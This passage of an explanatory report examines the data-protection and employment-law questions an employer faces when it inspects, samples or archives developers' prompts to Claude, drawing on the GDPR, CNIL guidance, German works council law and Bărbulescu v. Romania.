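- Some of Anthropic's models, including Claude Fable 5.2, require data retention by default, usually for 30 days. Anthropic's *I need to be HIPAA compliant, can I use Claude?* describes this as "limited data retention and review" for safety work, so the customer's text may also get a review at Anthropic.
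- Anthropic may keep a session for up to two years if it flags the session for a policy violation, and it may keep data when the law requires it.
- It binds only Anthropic. A hook supplier or cloud gateway can still store the text, and the laptop keeps its own copy.

Anthropic lets API customers limit the effect of the model rule by turning on 30-day retention for one workspace, where developers can use the restricted models, and keeping zero data retention in the others.

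### What the GDPR requires

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the employer is the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. A company that handles the data on the employer's behalf, such as a model vendor or gateway seller, is normally a processor.

Article 5 lets an employer process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and limits how long it may keep that data. An employer has a good reason to scan prompts to stop customer records from leaving the company, but it would struggle to justify keeping every prompt for six years for that purpose alone. It also can't freely reuse security records for a purpose incompatible with the original one, such as ranking developers by how often they get stuck.

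Article 28 requires a contract with each processor. The processor must follow the employer's documented instructions, keep the data confidential and secure, and get permission before it brings in another company. It must also submit to audits and delete or return the data when the service ends. An employer that uses vendor audit records or a self-hosted gateway needs such a contract with the model provider. It needs a second contract if it uses a cloud gateway or hooks with an outside supplier. If it runs a self-hosted gateway in a public cloud, it also needs a contract with the cloud host.

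Article 35 requires the employer to carry out an impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures to address them.

Developers also have rights over this data. The employer has to tell them about the processing, and they can ask for a copy of their personal data or, in some circumstances, ask the employer to erase it. Erasure is harder here because the Compliance API can't delete the transcript of a laptop session.

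When a company shortens its retention period, Anthropic immediately stops returning older sessions but still stores each message for the period that applied when it captured the message. A company that switches from the six-year default to 90 days would therefore hide its old transcripts without deleting them. It can avoid this by setting the shorter period before it enables the Compliance API.

### French guidance on decrypting employees' traffic

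CNIL, the French data protection authority, adopted non-binding guidance in January 2026 for employers that filter web traffic. The *Recommandation sur le déploiement d’un serveur mandataire web filtrant* (2026) covers proxies that decrypt HTTPS to block harmful websites and files, but excludes data loss prevention. CNIL's summary of the 14 responses to the draft, *Consultation sur le projet de recommandation sur le déploiement d’un serveur mandataire* (2026), confirms that exclusion.

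The guidance therefore doesn't settle whether an employer may scan prompts for customer records. It is still useful, because a proxy that decrypts traffic to Anthropic creates the same risk that worries CNIL: it breaks a secure channel and exposes the text. CNIL recommends that employers:

- leave traffic encrypted for sites without specific risks, such as banks, health services and public authorities
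- avoid storing decrypted content unless the proxy detects something malicious
- keep logs for six months to a year, and document the reason for any longer period
- consult staff representatives and the data protection officer, even when the law doesn't require it
- tell each user how the filter works, including that it applies when they work from home
- require administrators to sign a confidentiality clause and use multifactor authentication

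For a proxy that runs as an outside service, CNIL also recommends checking whether the supplier can access decrypted data from outside the EU, and replacing users' names with codes before logs go to the supplier. Contrary to this second recommendation, an inference hook by default sends the developer's email address with the conversation.

CNIL accepts an employer's legitimate interest in security as a legal basis for using an inspection proxy, provided the employer weighs it against the interests of staff. It doesn't regard the GDPR's general duty to secure data as a legal obligation to install one, so a gateway seller that tells customers the GDPR requires them to inspect traffic would be overstating the law, at least on CNIL's reading.

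CNIL advises an impact assessment if processing meets at least two of four criteria: sensitive data, large scale, vulnerable people and systematic monitoring. Employees can count as vulnerable because their employer has power over them. Inspecting every developer's prompts would probably meet the vulnerability and monitoring criteria, even at a small company.

The six-year default for keeping session transcripts is far longer than CNIL's limits for proxies. A French employer could argue that an audit archive has a different purpose from a web filter, but it should document that argument before turning the archive on.

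### The German works council

In Germany, a works council represents a company's employees. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives it a say in "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees" (translation quoted by the law firm Luther).

According to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?*, the Federal Labour Court applies this rule to any equipment suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Markgraf (2024) adds that the rule covers systems that collect such data unintentionally or only store data that another system collected.

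All four designs would therefore probably need the works council's involvement. An employer may want a gateway only to protect customers' records, but it could also reveal that a developer had been stuck for days. An archive that imports transcripts from Anthropic would also need the council's involvement, because storing the data is enough to require it.

Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act* explains that the employer can act only if the works council agrees. If they can't agree, an arbitration board decides. Luther, writing from the employer's side, calls the case law overly rigid and complains that some works councils obstruct new systems for the sake of it. But the required agreement could also set useful rules, such as naming who may open a transcript, requiring a specific suspicion first, and prohibiting the use of transcripts in performance reviews.

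### *Bărbulescu v. Romania*

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, decided on 5 September 2017, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights considered how far an employer may read employees' messages. Bogdan Bărbulescu had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company, which banned personal use of its computers, recorded his messages for several days, confronted him with a transcript that included private messages to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him.

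By 11 votes to 6, the court found that Romania's courts had failed to protect his right to private life. Even though the company had banned personal use, those courts should have properly examined whether it had warned him in advance about the extent of the monitoring and that it might read the content of his messages.

The judgment tells national courts to examine:

- whether the employee received clear notice before the monitoring began
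- how extensive the monitoring was, and whether it covered content or only the flow of messages
- whether the employer had good reasons, which must be stronger for reading content
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what the employer did with the results
- what safeguards the employee had

The judgment binds states rather than companies, so a developer would normally start in a national court. A vague policy that "the company may monitor its systems" would be a weak defence for an employer that inspects prompts. In its notice, the employer should tell developers that a scanner reads every prompt, and whether and when a person can open the full text. The employer should also be able to explain why metadata or a check on the laptop wouldn't be enough.

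### An extra reader or a longer archive

The best privacy argument for a proxy is that it can mask data before the vendor receives it. A company-owned proxy that stores no text also leaves the fewest copies of the data of any option in the table.

But masking mainly protects customers. The proxy has to read the developer's whole prompt to find customers' names, and it won't remove the developer's own remark about the hospital unless somebody writes a rule for it. Using a cloud gateway also gives the text to a company that wouldn't otherwise have it.

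Built-in records don't involve that extra company, but they are kept for six years instead of 30 days by default, and anyone with the right key can read the full text. Customers who use their own encryption keys have some extra protection, since Anthropic can't return the transcripts while that key is revoked.

The better choice depends on whom the company wants to protect. A self-hosted gateway that masks text and stores nothing protects customers' data better. Developers are affected less by who runs the server than by whether a manager can later search their prompts by name. A gateway log can create that risk as easily as Anthropic's transcripts can.

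### Narrower settings

A company doesn't have to choose between reading everything and reading nothing.

| Choice | What somebody can still learn | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metadata only | Who used which model, when and at what cost | It can't detect customer records in a prompt |
| Sampling | The full text of some conversations | Most turns go unchecked |
| Inspection without storage | Whether the scanner objected | Nobody can investigate a leak that the scanner missed |
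| Excluded roles | Everything from everyone else | The excluded people have no server-side check |

Metadata can still be intrusive. Sasidharan and colleagues report that PayPal's usage records name the caller, and that its gateway can send leaders a digest of budget notifications about people in their organisations. An employer in Germany would probably need its works council's agreement to do this, even if it stored no prompts.

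Sampling exposes a larger share of a session than the sampling rate, because each inspected turn includes the earlier conversation. With inference hooks set to 10%, the supplier would receive on average about 3.5 of the instructions in a nine-instruction session, or 39%, assuming turns are sampled independently and nothing shortens the conversation. Shadow mode does not improve developers' privacy, because Anthropic still sends their text to the server. The company therefore needs its notices and contracts in place before a trial starts.

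Inspection without storage comes closest to CNIL's advice. The server scans the text, returns a verdict and deletes the text. A company could make one exception for a passage that caused a denial, keeping it for a few weeks so that the developer can dispute a false alarm. It should keep that passage out of the reference that the server returns to Anthropic, because Anthropic logs the reference in the activity feed, which it retains for six years, and instructs developers not to put personal data there.

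An organisation could exclude the role assigned to works council members, who may use Claude to draft confidential advice for colleagues, so that their prompts never reach the hook server. However, the exclusion applies only to hooks. Anthropic's transcript capture depends on the organisation's Compliance API setting, so it would probably still record those sessions.

A company can combine any of these choices with limits on access and retention. Anthropic's *Visibility*, part of a training course, describes a company, Pluto, that gives the transcripts to one named reviewer. Its payments team needs a shorter retention period than the other teams, so Pluto applies that period to everyone. The reviewer copies anything the company must keep longer to Pluto's own archive before Anthropic deletes it. Pluto must also set a deletion date for that copy, or the shorter period at Anthropic achieves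 little.
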